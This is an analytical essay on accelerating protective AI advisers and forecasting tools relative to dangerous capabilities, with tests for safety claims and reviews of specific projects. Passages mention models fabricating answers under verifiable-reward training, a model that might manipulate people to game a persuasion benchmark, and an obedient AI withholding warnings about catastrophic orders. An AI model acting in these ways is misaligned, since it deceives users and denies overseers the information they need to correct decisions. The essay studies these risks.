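AI that can help negotiators model a missile dispute within days may also be able to design the missiles about as quickly. A warning about a weapon is most useful before a government builds it, so the epistemic strategy depends on which capabilities arrive first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in their 2025 essay for Forethought that people can change this order, because even a small speed-up might let a protective capability arrive before the danger it addresses.

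### A gain of five months

Suppose AI will be able to build the automated missile network in 24 months, and an AI adviser that can foresee how two such networks would interact will, by default, be ready in 27. For three months, the head of government could order the network without access to a good warning. A project that speeds up the adviser by five months would make it available in month 22, two months before the network becomes possible.

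Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think important applications with obvious commercial value might be brought forward by only weeks or months, and those that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years. They don't expect a gain of decades, because companies tend to build valuable products soon after they become feasible. But while AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months.

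Nobody can predict to the month when these tools or dangerous capabilities will arrive. If the error in the forecast gap between the two dates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months, the value of a five-month gain depends heavily on how large the forecast gap was before the gain.

| When the adviser is due by default | Chance it comes first | Chance after a five-month gain |
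|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the danger | 98% | 99.8% |
| 3 months after | 31% | 63% |
| 12 months after | 2% | 12% |
| 24 months after | Less than 0.01% | About 0.1% |

The argument is strong for tools that would otherwise arrive at about the same time as the danger, and weak for tools that are years behind. The adviser also has to be in use, not just available. If it is ready in month 22 but the defence ministry needs four months to buy and test it, the ministry won't start using it until month 26, which is still too late.

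The proposal is a form of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. It also resembles defensive acceleration (def/acc), a movement to build technologies that protect society. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the proposal as def/acc applied to AI, with more emphasis on existential risk than on defending society in general.

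Differential development can also mean slowing dangerous technologies down. In the example, delaying the network by four months would have the same effect on the order as finishing the adviser four months early, and it would give people more time to build every other protective tool. Forethought considers speeding up useful applications more promising because almost everyone welcomes them and one group can build them alone. People who want the dangerous technology would oppose a delay, and the delay would fail if another developer built the technology instead.

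However, the ability to act alone also produces the unilateralist's curse. A group that wrongly believes its tool is protective can build it without asking anyone. Developers should therefore get outside opinions before speeding up development of the riskier tools, such as those for making binding threats.

### Four ways to speed up a tool

Developers need suitable data to train a model and some way to tell whether it is improving. To train an adviser that catches serious mistakes, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of mistakes already identified in past decisions. For instance, someone could assemble several hundred old military plans, each with a note of what the planners overlooked. To help automate research in a field, its researchers could save the working notes and conversations they rarely publish.

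A good test gives developers a target. If a computer can score the test, a system can learn from huge numbers of attempts, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Testers could evaluate a negotiation tool by giving two volunteers secret lists of what they want, asking the tool to propose a deal, and comparing that deal with the best one available. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a prize for better tests might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

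Developers can also improve a finished model with scaffolding, which is software that organises how the model works on a task. A scaffold for the head of government's adviser might have one copy of the model propose a policy, another respond as the rival would, and a third look for errors in both. The next model might do all this without a scaffold, but building one could still be worthwhile if it is useful during a critical period or produces good data for training later systems.

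Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research and development. If a company can run the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers, assigning 1% of them to forecasting would create a team of 1,000. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want to persuade company leaders and governments in advance to reserve computing power for protective applications.

Sometimes people don't use an AI tool for reasons that have little to do with the AI itself. MYCIN gave good advice but took too long to use. A defence ministry might refuse to send its plans to a company's servers, however good the company's AI adviser was. In such cases, a better interface, a trusted brand or a secure way to run the system could speed up adoption more than a better model would.

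Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk focus on speeding up such applications now. They think more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become very important. Their reasons are that few people have explored this work, that it could direct AI labour far exceeding what any group of humans could supply, and that many people can do it in parallel without competing for the attention of the same few politicians.

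These are reasons to do more of the work, but they don't imply a particular percentage, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't calculate one. Besides people working on epistemic tools, their 30% includes people who work on tools for treaties, automated safety research, information security and the detection of dangerous pathogens. Someone could therefore accept the whole recommendation and still think only a small share of the field should work on AI advisers.

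### Work that will still matter in two years

Finnveden is more worried that such work won't last. In his essay for Forethought, he expects many improvements to become irrelevant within a couple of years and offers two filters for choosing projects that will last longer.

His first filter is to avoid work that more computing power will make obsolete. It is based on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that make good use of computation have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. His second filter is to avoid work that industry already has a strong incentive to do, such as making AI agents that can work on longer tasks. A small group would probably do such work later and worse than the big companies.

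Automatic question generation, in which AI systems write, answer and score their own forecasting questions, does well on the first filter. More computing power produces more questions, and so more data for training and testing. In 2024 Finnveden was mainly concerned that models might not be good enough to make this easy. Two years later, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* generates new questions automatically, which makes this concern less important.

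The second filter is now harder to pass because companies sell AI forecasts and have good reason to generate questions about prices, sales and elections. A public-spirited project could focus on subjects with fewer customers, such as how rival states respond to military exercises or whether governments keep to arms agreements.

A forecasting scaffold with fixed steps does worse because it builds in a human forecaster's method. It might have a model find the base rate (how often similar events have happened), list reasons for and against, make five estimates and average them. Finnveden expects future systems to use base rates too, but to move flexibly between kinds of evidence without a fixed sequence. Companies that sell forecasts also have an incentive to build scaffolds.

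Scaffolds can still give an advantage for a while, as Cassi AI's apparently did on ForecastBench. But if a scaffold keeps its advantage for six months and the critical period is from month 22 to month 26, finishing it in month 6 won't help much. A group might do better to keep a skilled team together and build the scaffold in month 20.

Finnveden allows for this sort of exception. A temporary project can train people who will later improve better models, show governments and AI companies what AI advice will soon be able to do, and start a track record early. For these purposes, it doesn't matter much if the software is obsolete within a year. He is only somewhat convinced by the case for demonstrations, though, because people may judge AI by how clever it seems in general rather than by a specialised demonstration.

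Two other kinds of work pass both filters fairly well. One is research on eliciting knowledge from an AI system when people can't check its answers. A system trained to predict share prices might learn interesting theories about the economy, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. Better ways to elicit and check such knowledge would help most in fields with poor feedback.

The other is experiments on which arguments help people find the truth and which mislead them. These are more urgent than much AI research because researchers can't make people forget past events, so they have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. They may be able to test an AI system on past events even years from now, if they can keep later information out of its training data.

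### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

If companies will build good advisers as soon as they can, a charitable project may only do work they would have done anyway. Suppose half of the five-month gain comes from work that a company would otherwise have paid for. The true gain is then two and a half months, and the adviser is ready halfway through month 25, still after the dangerous capability arrives.

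Forethought accepts that funding these tools early may make no lasting difference, for several reasons. Companies may already take the best opportunities early. They may invest less in an application once someone else funds it, leaving progress no faster than before. Or automation may soon make the work so cheap that doing it early was a waste. But companies may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough to matter if the tools and dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Funders can also choose applications with few paying customers, or work that will be slow to automate because it involves people or biological experiments.

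This objection is strongest for short-range forecasting. One developer quickly and cheaply built the AI that won the Metaculus Cup, and businesses will pay for accurate predictions. Forethought itself thinks people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting tools.

Companies have less reason to build a system that helps a legislature find hidden weapons contracts, or one that helps two hostile states check a treaty. These systems have few customers, and some of the most important ones may not want to buy. A company may also earn less from an adviser that tells a president he is wrong than from one that helps him win an argument. Forethought said in April 2026 that it was fairly confident people could already build several very useful epistemic tools with existing models, and that nobody had done so. That is a judgment rather than a survey of the market, but it suggests that companies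 leave some gaps.

### Whether the work would speed up the danger

Work on better advisers might also make AI more capable in general. Suppose the project finishes the adviser in month 22, but its methods also help weapons designers. The adviser still comes first if the network is finished one month sooner as a result, but a two-month speedup erases the project's lead.

Even in the one-month case, people have a month less for all their other preparations. Forethought proposes comparing the benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress came later. People disagree widely about how much a delay is worth.

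The effect on AI progress should vary a lot between tools. A negotiation tool contributes little to core AI research. It might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, but it might also slow it by employing talented people who would otherwise have worked on more powerful models. Forethought expects the overall effect to be very small. Automating research is riskier, because methods that work in one field may help in another.

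Epistemic tools fall between these cases. A system that can predict which government policies will work might also help an AI company choose which experiments to run. To avoid one obvious danger, Finnveden advises against working on general methods for training models with artificial data, even though his most ambitious forecasting experiments would need them. He thinks those methods would be very useful for AI capabilities and that companies will develop them without help.

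The safest parts of an adviser to develop are those that weapons designers and AI companies have little use for, such as a record of broken treaties, a test for political bias or a way for a parliament to inspect the adviser's evidence. Work on these parts is also less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway. Better general reasoning could still be valuable, but it is harder to show that it would help protect against dangerous capabilities more than it would advance them.

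### Cheap feedback and the fields that lack it

Wei Dai gives a reason to expect protective tools to be much more than three months late. Dai has warned for several years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, partly because these fields lack the plentiful data and fast, easily obtained feedback that current training methods need. AI can't learn to design treaties by trying out millions of them, for example, the way it can learn to code by running programs that take seconds to test.

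Dai therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding, technology and the manipulation of people much more than the fields that could guide how people use them. AI might even slow those fields down if it is better at producing plausible arguments than at making real progress. In the example, his view might mean that the adviser arrives in month 48, in which case a five-month gain would be almost useless.

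Finnveden sees the same difference but thinks it is partly an opportunity. He distinguishes "understanding", such as forecasting, policy and philosophy, from "building", such as coding and biological research. Building has better feedback, and it is usually easier to model exactly with mathematics, easier to divide into specialised parts and less political. If the two activities need different methods, people may be able to speed one up without the other. He suspects, without being confident, that faster progress in understanding would be good.

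Nobody seems to have measured directly how far AI's philosophical and strategic reasoning lags behind its coding. The evidence from 2026 comes from separate tests, which are hard to compare.

AI has become very good in subjects where answers are easy to check. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six leading physics benchmarks, which found that the best models solve a broad range of well-defined problems with near-perfect accuracy. Earlier scores were lower largely because of errors in the questions and the grading. Correcting these errors raised the score on one benchmark from 61.0% to 87.2%. Since grading can go this wrong even in physics, a low score for a philosophical argument might sometimes be due to a grading error too.

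Models are also getting better at judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranked models on this task and found that newer ones were typically better than older ones from the same company. For example, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. The ranking broadly followed general ability, even though training for safety or helpfulness might have made models worse at questioning accepted ideas. These results count against the view that philosophical ability has stopped improving. They don't show how fast it is improving, and judging an argument is easier than noticing a question nobody has asked.

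AI's results in strategy depend on how clear the rules are. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on computer-generated betting games for two players with hidden information, so that they couldn't rely on games they had seen before. In the 27 games where the best possible strategy was known, the leading models did as well as that strategy guarantees, while weaker models lost. But a betting game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AI can practise this kind of strategy easily.

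*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Researchers asked models about the early stages of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about deterrence, military positions and material limits. They were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous situations with many participants. The war was still going on when the researchers wrote the paper, so they could not yet check everything.

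*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which tested six models in four geopolitical simulations designed for students, says that systematic comparisons between models and human decision-makers in realistic simulations "remain scarce". So when models do badly at messy politics, it isn't clear whether people would do better.

Another worry is that progress in mathematics and coding could damage other kinds of thinking. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay on a small blog, examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks a model's answers and the model learns from the correct ones. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get no reward, the training doesn't encourage the model to admit ignorance. In one test of factual questions about people, OpenAI's o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

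This training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments, models with this training solved more mathematics and coding problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many attempts. Other researchers dispute this result. People can recover some variety by asking for several different answers, so the loss may be temporary.

The essay suggests that a model saved partway through training might be better at philosophy than the finished version. It proposes that companies save copies before and after each training stage, and that trained philosophers grade how each copy reasons, including whether it notices a false assumption in the question. The essay identifies no such test, so it is plausible but unproven that later training harms philosophical reasoning.

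The gap could also grow because some models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever did in training, as James Tillman observes in a November 2026 essay on Forethought's newsletter. He thinks this probably works best where a system can easily recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. If so, a government that spent heavily on computation could find weaknesses in a rival's computers, while the same computation would do little to improve advice on whether to attack. Tillman expects the method to spread to other subjects as AI gets better at recognising gradual progress in them.

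Dai acknowledges that AI might eventually speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because work in those fields mostly doesn't have to wait for experiments, as science often does. This would require AI that can tell good arguments from bad ones without feedback from reality. Dai points out that people can answer every argument with counterarguments, and those with further replies, so the number of lines of argument to explore grows exponentially. AI systems with poor judgment could explore a vast number of them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

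The evidence supports a milder form of Dai's objection. AI isn't weak at every kind of strategy, and its philosophical judgment is improving. But its best results are in tasks with clear answers, and how far it lags on other tasks is unknown. To measure this lag, researchers could give several generations of models both coding tasks and unfamiliar policy or philosophy questions, have experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the rates of improvement.

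In reply to a reader of *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber suggests three possible remedies, which are changing how models learn, investing heavily in data and feedback on hard-to-check reasoning, or building extensive scaffolding around models. Changing how models learn might speed up AI in general. He thinks scaffolding is less likely to make the models themselves more capable.

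Dai would rather pause AI development now and use the time to make AI better at philosophy and strategy. If there is no pause, he thinks good strategic advice may be more important than philosophical competence, particularly advice at the highest level, such as which goals and questions a government should consider. AI companies will probably develop the strategic skills needed for concrete tasks anyway, but they may neglect high-level strategy, so it passes Finnveden's second filter.

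### When AI does the research

All these estimates could change if AI takes over most of the work of building the tools. In its April 2026 essay, Forethought says the main obstacle two years earlier was that the underlying models weren't good enough. By 2026 many useful tools were possible, and the main obstacle was a shortage of people to develop them. Once AI can do the development, Forethought expects the obstacles to be computing power, getting people to adopt and trust the tools, and finding ground truth to judge them against.

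Suppose the adviser's 27 months consist of 18 months of development and nine months of persuading officials to trust and use it. Automated research cuts development to two months, so the adviser is in use in month 11. But automation also speeds up work on the missile network, which is now possible in month 8. Even if developers could finish the adviser instantly, officials wouldn't be using it until month 9. If the ministry were already used to working with a rough version when the good one came out, adoption might take only five more months, and the adviser would be in use in month 7.

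Some early work looks wasteful because a group might spend a year on software that an AI system could later write in an afternoon. But human judgment will become relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. If an adviser needs 10,000 careful human assessments of past decisions, adding more AI programmers can't produce them. Forethought suggests gathering such data now and starting to record how researchers discuss their work, since both happen at human speed.

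It also recommends designing self-play processes now, because models might be able to learn a great deal from a well-designed process before they can invent one. A badly designed process could cause epistemic misalignment on questions without clear answers.

A charity that can afford a few engineers may not be able to afford the computing power for thousands of AI researchers, so Forethought wants to interest AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments early. Finnveden would start some projects inside AI companies, because outside groups may be unable to compete once companies keep their best models to themselves. He would eventually like to help governments directly, but tentatively suggests improving the tools elsewhere first because governments are harder to work with.

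All this assumes enough time between the first very capable automated researchers and the first irreversible dangers. *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* explicitly assumes that AI progress will be slow enough for good tools to become cheap and widely available before it is too late. If automated research produced a dangerous weapon within weeks, few ministries could buy, test and learn to trust a new AI adviser in time, and the head of government would have to rely on whatever adviser he was already using.

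## Whether this is a safety strategy or ordinary decision support

If the head of government relies on whatever adviser he already uses, improving that adviser may look like ordinary software development. Governments and companies bought decision-support software long before anyone worried about obedient AI. A sceptic can therefore object that "AI for epistemics" is a new name for decision support that makes the same work sound more important.

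### The relabelling objection

Almost anything that improves decisions will sometimes prevent a disaster. A search engine or a better filing system might lead an official to a report showing that a missile sensor is faulty. If that is enough to make something a safety measure, nearly every useful product is one, and the label can't help a funder choose between them.

A company can also easily call its research assistant a safety strategy, because hardly any result would count against the claim that it makes catastrophe less likely. Years without a catastrophe fit the claim, and after a catastrophe the company can say that too few people were using the assistant. By contrast, anyone can disprove the claim that a model refuses to help build weapons by getting it to help.

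Supporters sometimes make strong claims. The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, said in *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* (2025) that its new programme for people building reasoning tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk". The foundation worries that leaders will be disoriented during rapid change, misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate. It hopes that better tools will calm races, stop small cliques from exploiting less organised groups and prevent terrible errors of judgment. These benefits are plausible, but the announcement gives no way to tell whether a tool has produced any of them.

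People with quite different aims also pay for similar work. The foundation shared the cost of a test of how chatbots influence opinions with the Institute for Humane Studies, the Cosmos Institute and the free-speech group FIRE. Cosmos and FIRE also run a joint grant programme for "truth-seeking" AI. The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists writing tools that preserve the user's own voice among the early prototypes from its first winners. A 2026 grant call on the website fundsforNGOs (deadline 31 May) puts forecasting systems under the same heading as systems that accelerate research. Accelerating research might bring a dangerous weapon sooner, so the same heading can include tools that increase a risk as well as those that reduce it.

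The label "safety strategy" could do harm if people acted on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30% of the people working on existential risk to speed up helpful AI applications. If many of them built research assistants that companies would have built anyway, the field would lose their work on other protections and gain almost nothing in return.

A tool with ordinary uses can still reduce a particular risk, though the objection is right that general usefulness is no evidence of safety. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals with teletype machines, which newspapers used every day. The line was a safety measure because it let the two governments reach each other quickly in a crisis. Similarly, supporters of an epistemic tool have to show which dangerous orders it would stop, and why those orders would otherwise go ahead.

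### The redundancy argument

Obedient AI might make that impossible to show, because a system that is really trying to serve its principal should warn him anyway. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The principal does not want the catastrophe that his order would cause.
2. The AI he orders to act is trying to do what he wants.
3. The AI foresees the catastrophe.
4. It therefore warns him before it acts.
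5. He believes the warning and withdraws the order.

A separate adviser would then have told him only what he already knew. If the first premise is false because he accepts the harm, he would ignore the adviser too. So separate epistemic tools add little in either case.

**The principal doesn't want the catastrophe.** The argument covers principals who are mistaken and those who accept the harm, but it considers only advice to the principal. An obedient AI that builds the missile network for the head of government has no duty to warn the legislature, and he may tell it not to. The legislators might have their own obedient AI, but it can't warn them about contracts it hasn't seen, so tools that help them discover the network are not redundant.

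The argument also leaves out rivals who can't trust each other. Even if each had an excellent AI that warned of an arms race, they would still need a system or model that both had reason to trust.

By definition, an obedient AI tries to do what its user wants. But the user may also want to avoid interruptions, which affects whether the AI warns him.

The AI may not foresee the catastrophe. Wei Dai fears that a system may be excellent at carrying out orders but poor at judging them. The head of government's AI could then build a flawless launch system without seeing that the rival will copy it.

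Even a system with good judgment may see too little of the plan. To keep its plan secret, a defence ministry might have one copy of the model write the radar software, another design the launch controls and a third negotiate with suppliers. Each job would look harmless, and none of the copies would be told that launches no longer need an officer's approval. An adviser with access to the whole plan could notice this.

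A separate adviser helps less if it uses the same underlying model as the AI carrying out the orders. Suppose that AI misses 40% of dangers. If the adviser also misses 40%, and its mistakes are independent, only 16% of dangers will get past both. But if the adviser misses nine-tenths of the dangers that the first system misses, the figure is 36%, hardly better than having no adviser. One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested training a separate language model for all such projects, with training data open to inspection. That reader was mainly concerned about political bias, but a separate model might also miss different dangers. It would cost far more than building a tool on top of an existing model.

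**The AI warns its principal before it acts.** The principal may never ask for the AI's opinion. On Christiano's account, an aligned assistant should still interrupt if it thinks millions might die. It is less clear what it should do if the principal has said, "Build it, and don't reopen the question of whether we should." He may have meant only to stop routine objections, or to stop all of them. An AI that follows the instruction strictly will not warn him.

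The warning may also come late. By the time he gives the order, he may have promised the network to his allies and announced it to voters, so changing his mind would embarrass him. This is a reason to ask for advice months earlier, while he is still comparing options, but he could ask the same obedient AI then and wouldn't need a second system.

**He believes the warning.** He may trust an AI system because it has built things that work, but that is little evidence that it can forecast what a rival will do. A separate adviser whose past forecasts have been scored might persuade him when the first system couldn't, at least on questions similar to the ones scored.

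An invented example shows how much these gaps could matter. A principal gives 100 dangerous orders and would withdraw any of them if he believed a warning about it. If the AI foresees 70% of the dangers, mentions 80% of those, and persuades him 75% of the time when it does, it stops 42 orders. The other 58 go ahead, 30 because the AI didn't foresee the danger, 14 because it didn't mention it, and 14 because he didn't believe it. If the AI succeeded 95% of the time at each step, only about 14 orders would go ahead. The redundancy argument therefore becomes stronger as AI improves and is weakest during the transition that worries supporters most.

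Improving the obedient AI itself could close many of the same gaps. If developers trained it always to give one clear warning before an irreversible act, even when told not to comment, the warnings would stop about ten more of the 100 orders without any separate tool. Forethought similarly concedes that dedicated tools may prove no better than standard chatbots, and that the best strategy would then be to steer the companies that make the chatbots. The redundancy argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the principal needs separate products, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of better judgment in the AI he already uses.

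### Four tests for a safety claim

For a tool to reduce obedient-AI risk, there must be some dangerous order that would go ahead without it and does not go ahead with it. That requires the right person to use the tool, in time, and to learn something he would not have learned otherwise. The tool must also avoid causing as many catastrophes as it prevents. This gives four tests:

1. **It reaches those who command powerful systems**, or people who can stop them. The evidence would be a record of who uses the tool and for which decisions. Downloads and page views don't show this.
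2. **It acts before the order is carried out.** A project could show this by recording when the tool raised a danger and whether anyone could still change the plan.
3. **It corrects errors that commercial tools leave alone.** Researchers could give the same set of decisions to the tool and to the best ordinary chatbots, and count the dangers that only the tool finds. They would need to repeat this whenever a new chatbot came out.
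4. **It does not equally help a principal who means harm.** Testers could ask some teams to avoid a disaster and others to cause one, then measure how much the tool helps each.

The results of the first three tests multiply. Suppose leaders consult a tool about 20% of dangerous orders, it is in time for half of those, and in one in ten of those timely cases it prevents an order that other tools would have let through. It then stops 1% of dangerous orders, which may be well worth paying for if the tool is cheap. But if any of the three figures is zero, the tool prevents nothing. The fourth test matters because, as the break-even calculation showed, even a little help to malicious principals can cancel a small benefit.

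A tool could fail all four tests and still be excellent. A system that helps millions of people choose a doctor would do a lot of good, and its supporters could raise money for it on those grounds.

### Projects from the 2025 fellowship and after

The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows explored possible tools, built prototypes and could present them to funders at the end. According to a later reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects are continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, and the foundation is considering more fellowships but hasn't decided. Twelve weeks is far too short to change how a defence ministry makes decisions, so early projects would probably do badly on the first test.

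One fellowship project, *Deep Future*, is an AI agent for scenario planning, which means preparing for several possible futures instead of predicting one. The agent sets a question and a time horizon, lists the forces already causing change, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It then combines the most uncertain ones into scenarios. For the missile network, the two main uncertainties might be whether the rival automates its own missiles and whether the sensors prove reliable. Combining them gives four futures, and the worst has two automated networks and bad sensors. The agent would then suggest plans that work in most of the four, and early signs of which one is arriving.

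Its developer says the agent completes a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes, though "not as good as an experienced facilitator". That is fast enough for almost any decision. He was offering the agent to a limited number of founding partners, and he reports no comparison of the decisions people make with and without it. A scenario planner objected in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think together. If so, a minister who reads a finished analysis alone may miss that benefit.

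The agent would be just as useful to someone plotting a coup. *Deep Future on the Orthogonal Bet* later describes it as an engine that "stress-tests your strategies against simulated futures", and a plotter could use it to find out how his strategy might fail.

The foundation also helped pay for an early AI writer for Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, reports that its notes got over 700,000 views in three weeks, and that one was the first AI-written note to win public approval. The system searches the web with Perplexity, a commercial research assistant, and drafts a note with Anthropic's Claude. It then checks that the linked page supports the note, and discards notes that answer sarcasm or correct something trivial. Its creator called it "mediocre" at the time, partly because it tended to claim that something hadn't happened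 after seeing only a few search results.

This early project may have helped to show that AI notes could work, but its advantage over commercial tools didn't last long. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and by June the platform's own company was running the most successful writer. Commercial chatbots also competed with the notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* cites an estimate that X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check a fact almost 1.4 million times, about 7.6% of all interactions with the two. It also describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok arrived than expected from the earlier trend.

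More AI notes can also mean more mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note about the No Kings protests that spread a false claim because people shared screenshots of it before volunteers had finished rating it.

### A benchmark for chatbot influence

The opinion test that the foundation funded with FIRE and others has produced the most careful results. It compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss policies in small groups and question experts. Researchers then measure how the citizens' opinions have changed. The idea is that people who disagree about which opinions are right may still agree that this is a fair way to change them.

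In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading language models. Most discussed one of 12 policy topics, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The association was statistically significant both for questions about American politics and for questions about how chatbots should behave. The control group showed no such pattern.

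Less reassuringly, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which deliberation had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Deliberation had also brought people's opinions closer together, but opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the control group.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot might move opinions in the same direction for different reasons, and they warn developers not to train models to match the polls. The warning is sensible because a model could learn to produce the right average shift by manipulating people.

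The benchmark could help a legislature reject a manipulative adviser before relying on it, which would contribute to safety. So far it gives a buyer little basis for choosing between models, because the six tested had very similar effects. It also tests opinions on public issues such as ranked-choice voting and carbon emissions, but a leader's adviser would mostly discuss matters on which no random sample of citizens has deliberated.

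### Angels on the shoulder

The most ambitious designs for individual decision-makers are Forethought's "angels-on-the-shoulder", which it published as a rough research note in January 2026. There are five:

- **Aligned recommender systems** choose what to show people by what they will be glad to have seen weeks later, rather than by what holds their attention.
- **Personalised learning systems** plan a course around what someone already knows and fit it into their day.
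- **Deep briefing** quickly gives anyone who faces a decision the sort of summary that a team of analysts would need days to prepare.
- **Reflection scaffolding** asks probing questions, much as a good coach would, to help people work out what they want.
- **Guardian angels** watch what someone is doing and speak up when they may be about to do something they will seriously regret.

Deep briefing would fill some of the gaps in the redundancy argument. It would gather the private background to a decision, check how similar situations have turned out, identify who has a stake in the result and look for weaknesses in each option. If the head of government used it before ordering the missile network, it would probably list the rival's response among the first considerations.

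A guardian angel would not need him to ask. It would check his messages and documents for common kinds of mistake and for signs that he was tired or angry. Depending on the danger, it might respond with a small visual cue, a question, a detailed warning or, optionally, an alert to a trusted outsider. A good obedient AI should do something close to this anyway, so the redundancy argument is strongest against this design.

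Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions they endorse that are bad for the world, although it thinks helping people decide better by their own standards is good overall. It also warns that those with most to gain from reflection may be the least likely to use it, which could matter especially for decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It suggests finding early customers for briefings and guardian angels in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. That makes commercial sense, but a tool that prevents bad trades would still have to reach the people who command powerful AI.

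### Applying the tests

The table also includes two commercial products: an AI forecasting service and a research assistant such as Perplexity. The judgments are rough, especially for the two sketches, which nobody has fully built.

| Project | Reaches those in command, or people who can stop them | Acts before the order is carried out | Corrects errors that commercial tools leave | Doesn't equally help a harmful principal |
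|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Future | Not shown | Yes, if they consult it | Possibly | Fails |
| Early AI notes writer | Only through the public | Rarely, since it answers public posts | At first | Passes |
| DeliberationBench | Not yet | Possibly, if buyers test advisers first | Probably | Mostly passes |
| Deep briefing (sketch) | Possible | Yes, if they consult it | Unclear | Fails |
| Guardian angel (sketch) | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear | Only if an outsider gets the alerts |
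| AI forecasting service | Anyone can buy it, but leaders' use is unproven | Yes, if they consult it | Fails, since it is a commercial tool | Fails |
| Commercial research assistant | Some leaders use chatbots | Yes, if they ask | Fails, since it is a commercial tool | Fails |

None of the seven projects clearly passes all four tests, so the sceptic is right that they should not yet be called safety measures against obedient AI. That might change with better evidence or different users.

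The commercial assistant comes closest to passing the first test. Sweden's prime minister already consults chatbots, without any persuasion from a safety organisation. Someone who wants to influence leaders' decisions soon might therefore achieve more by getting a chatbot company to improve how its product handles irreversible choices than by building a better adviser that leaders don't know about. Outsiders would find it hard to measure success, because they would need the company to reveal how leaders used the product.

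The two personal advisers fail the fourth test because whoever commands the tool gets all the benefit. Automated OSINT (analysis of publicly available information), from Forethought's separate sketch of tools for strategic awareness, has a better chance of passing. Forethought hopes it would give everyone professional-grade political analysis and expose self-serving behaviour. A dictator and his opponents could use it to study each other.

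A guardian angel could also pass the fourth test if it sent its alerts to someone the principal didn't control. No plotter would choose that option, so someone else would have to require it.

For example, a legislature could withhold funding for any weapon that fires without an officer's approval until an AI system has reviewed the complete plan. The system would look only for ways the plan could cause a disaster and would not suggest improvements to the weapon. The head of government and the defence committee would receive its findings at the same time. Before adopting the system, the legislature would check that it caught dangers that ordinary chatbots missed.

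This arrangement is designed to pass all four tests, but a determined leader could still get round it. He could split the network into parts that each look harmless, pay for the network from a secret budget or use the review to prepare his answers to the committee. The software itself would be ordinary decision support. Most of the protection would come from the legislature's power to withhold money, and the AI would help legislators use that power before the network was built.
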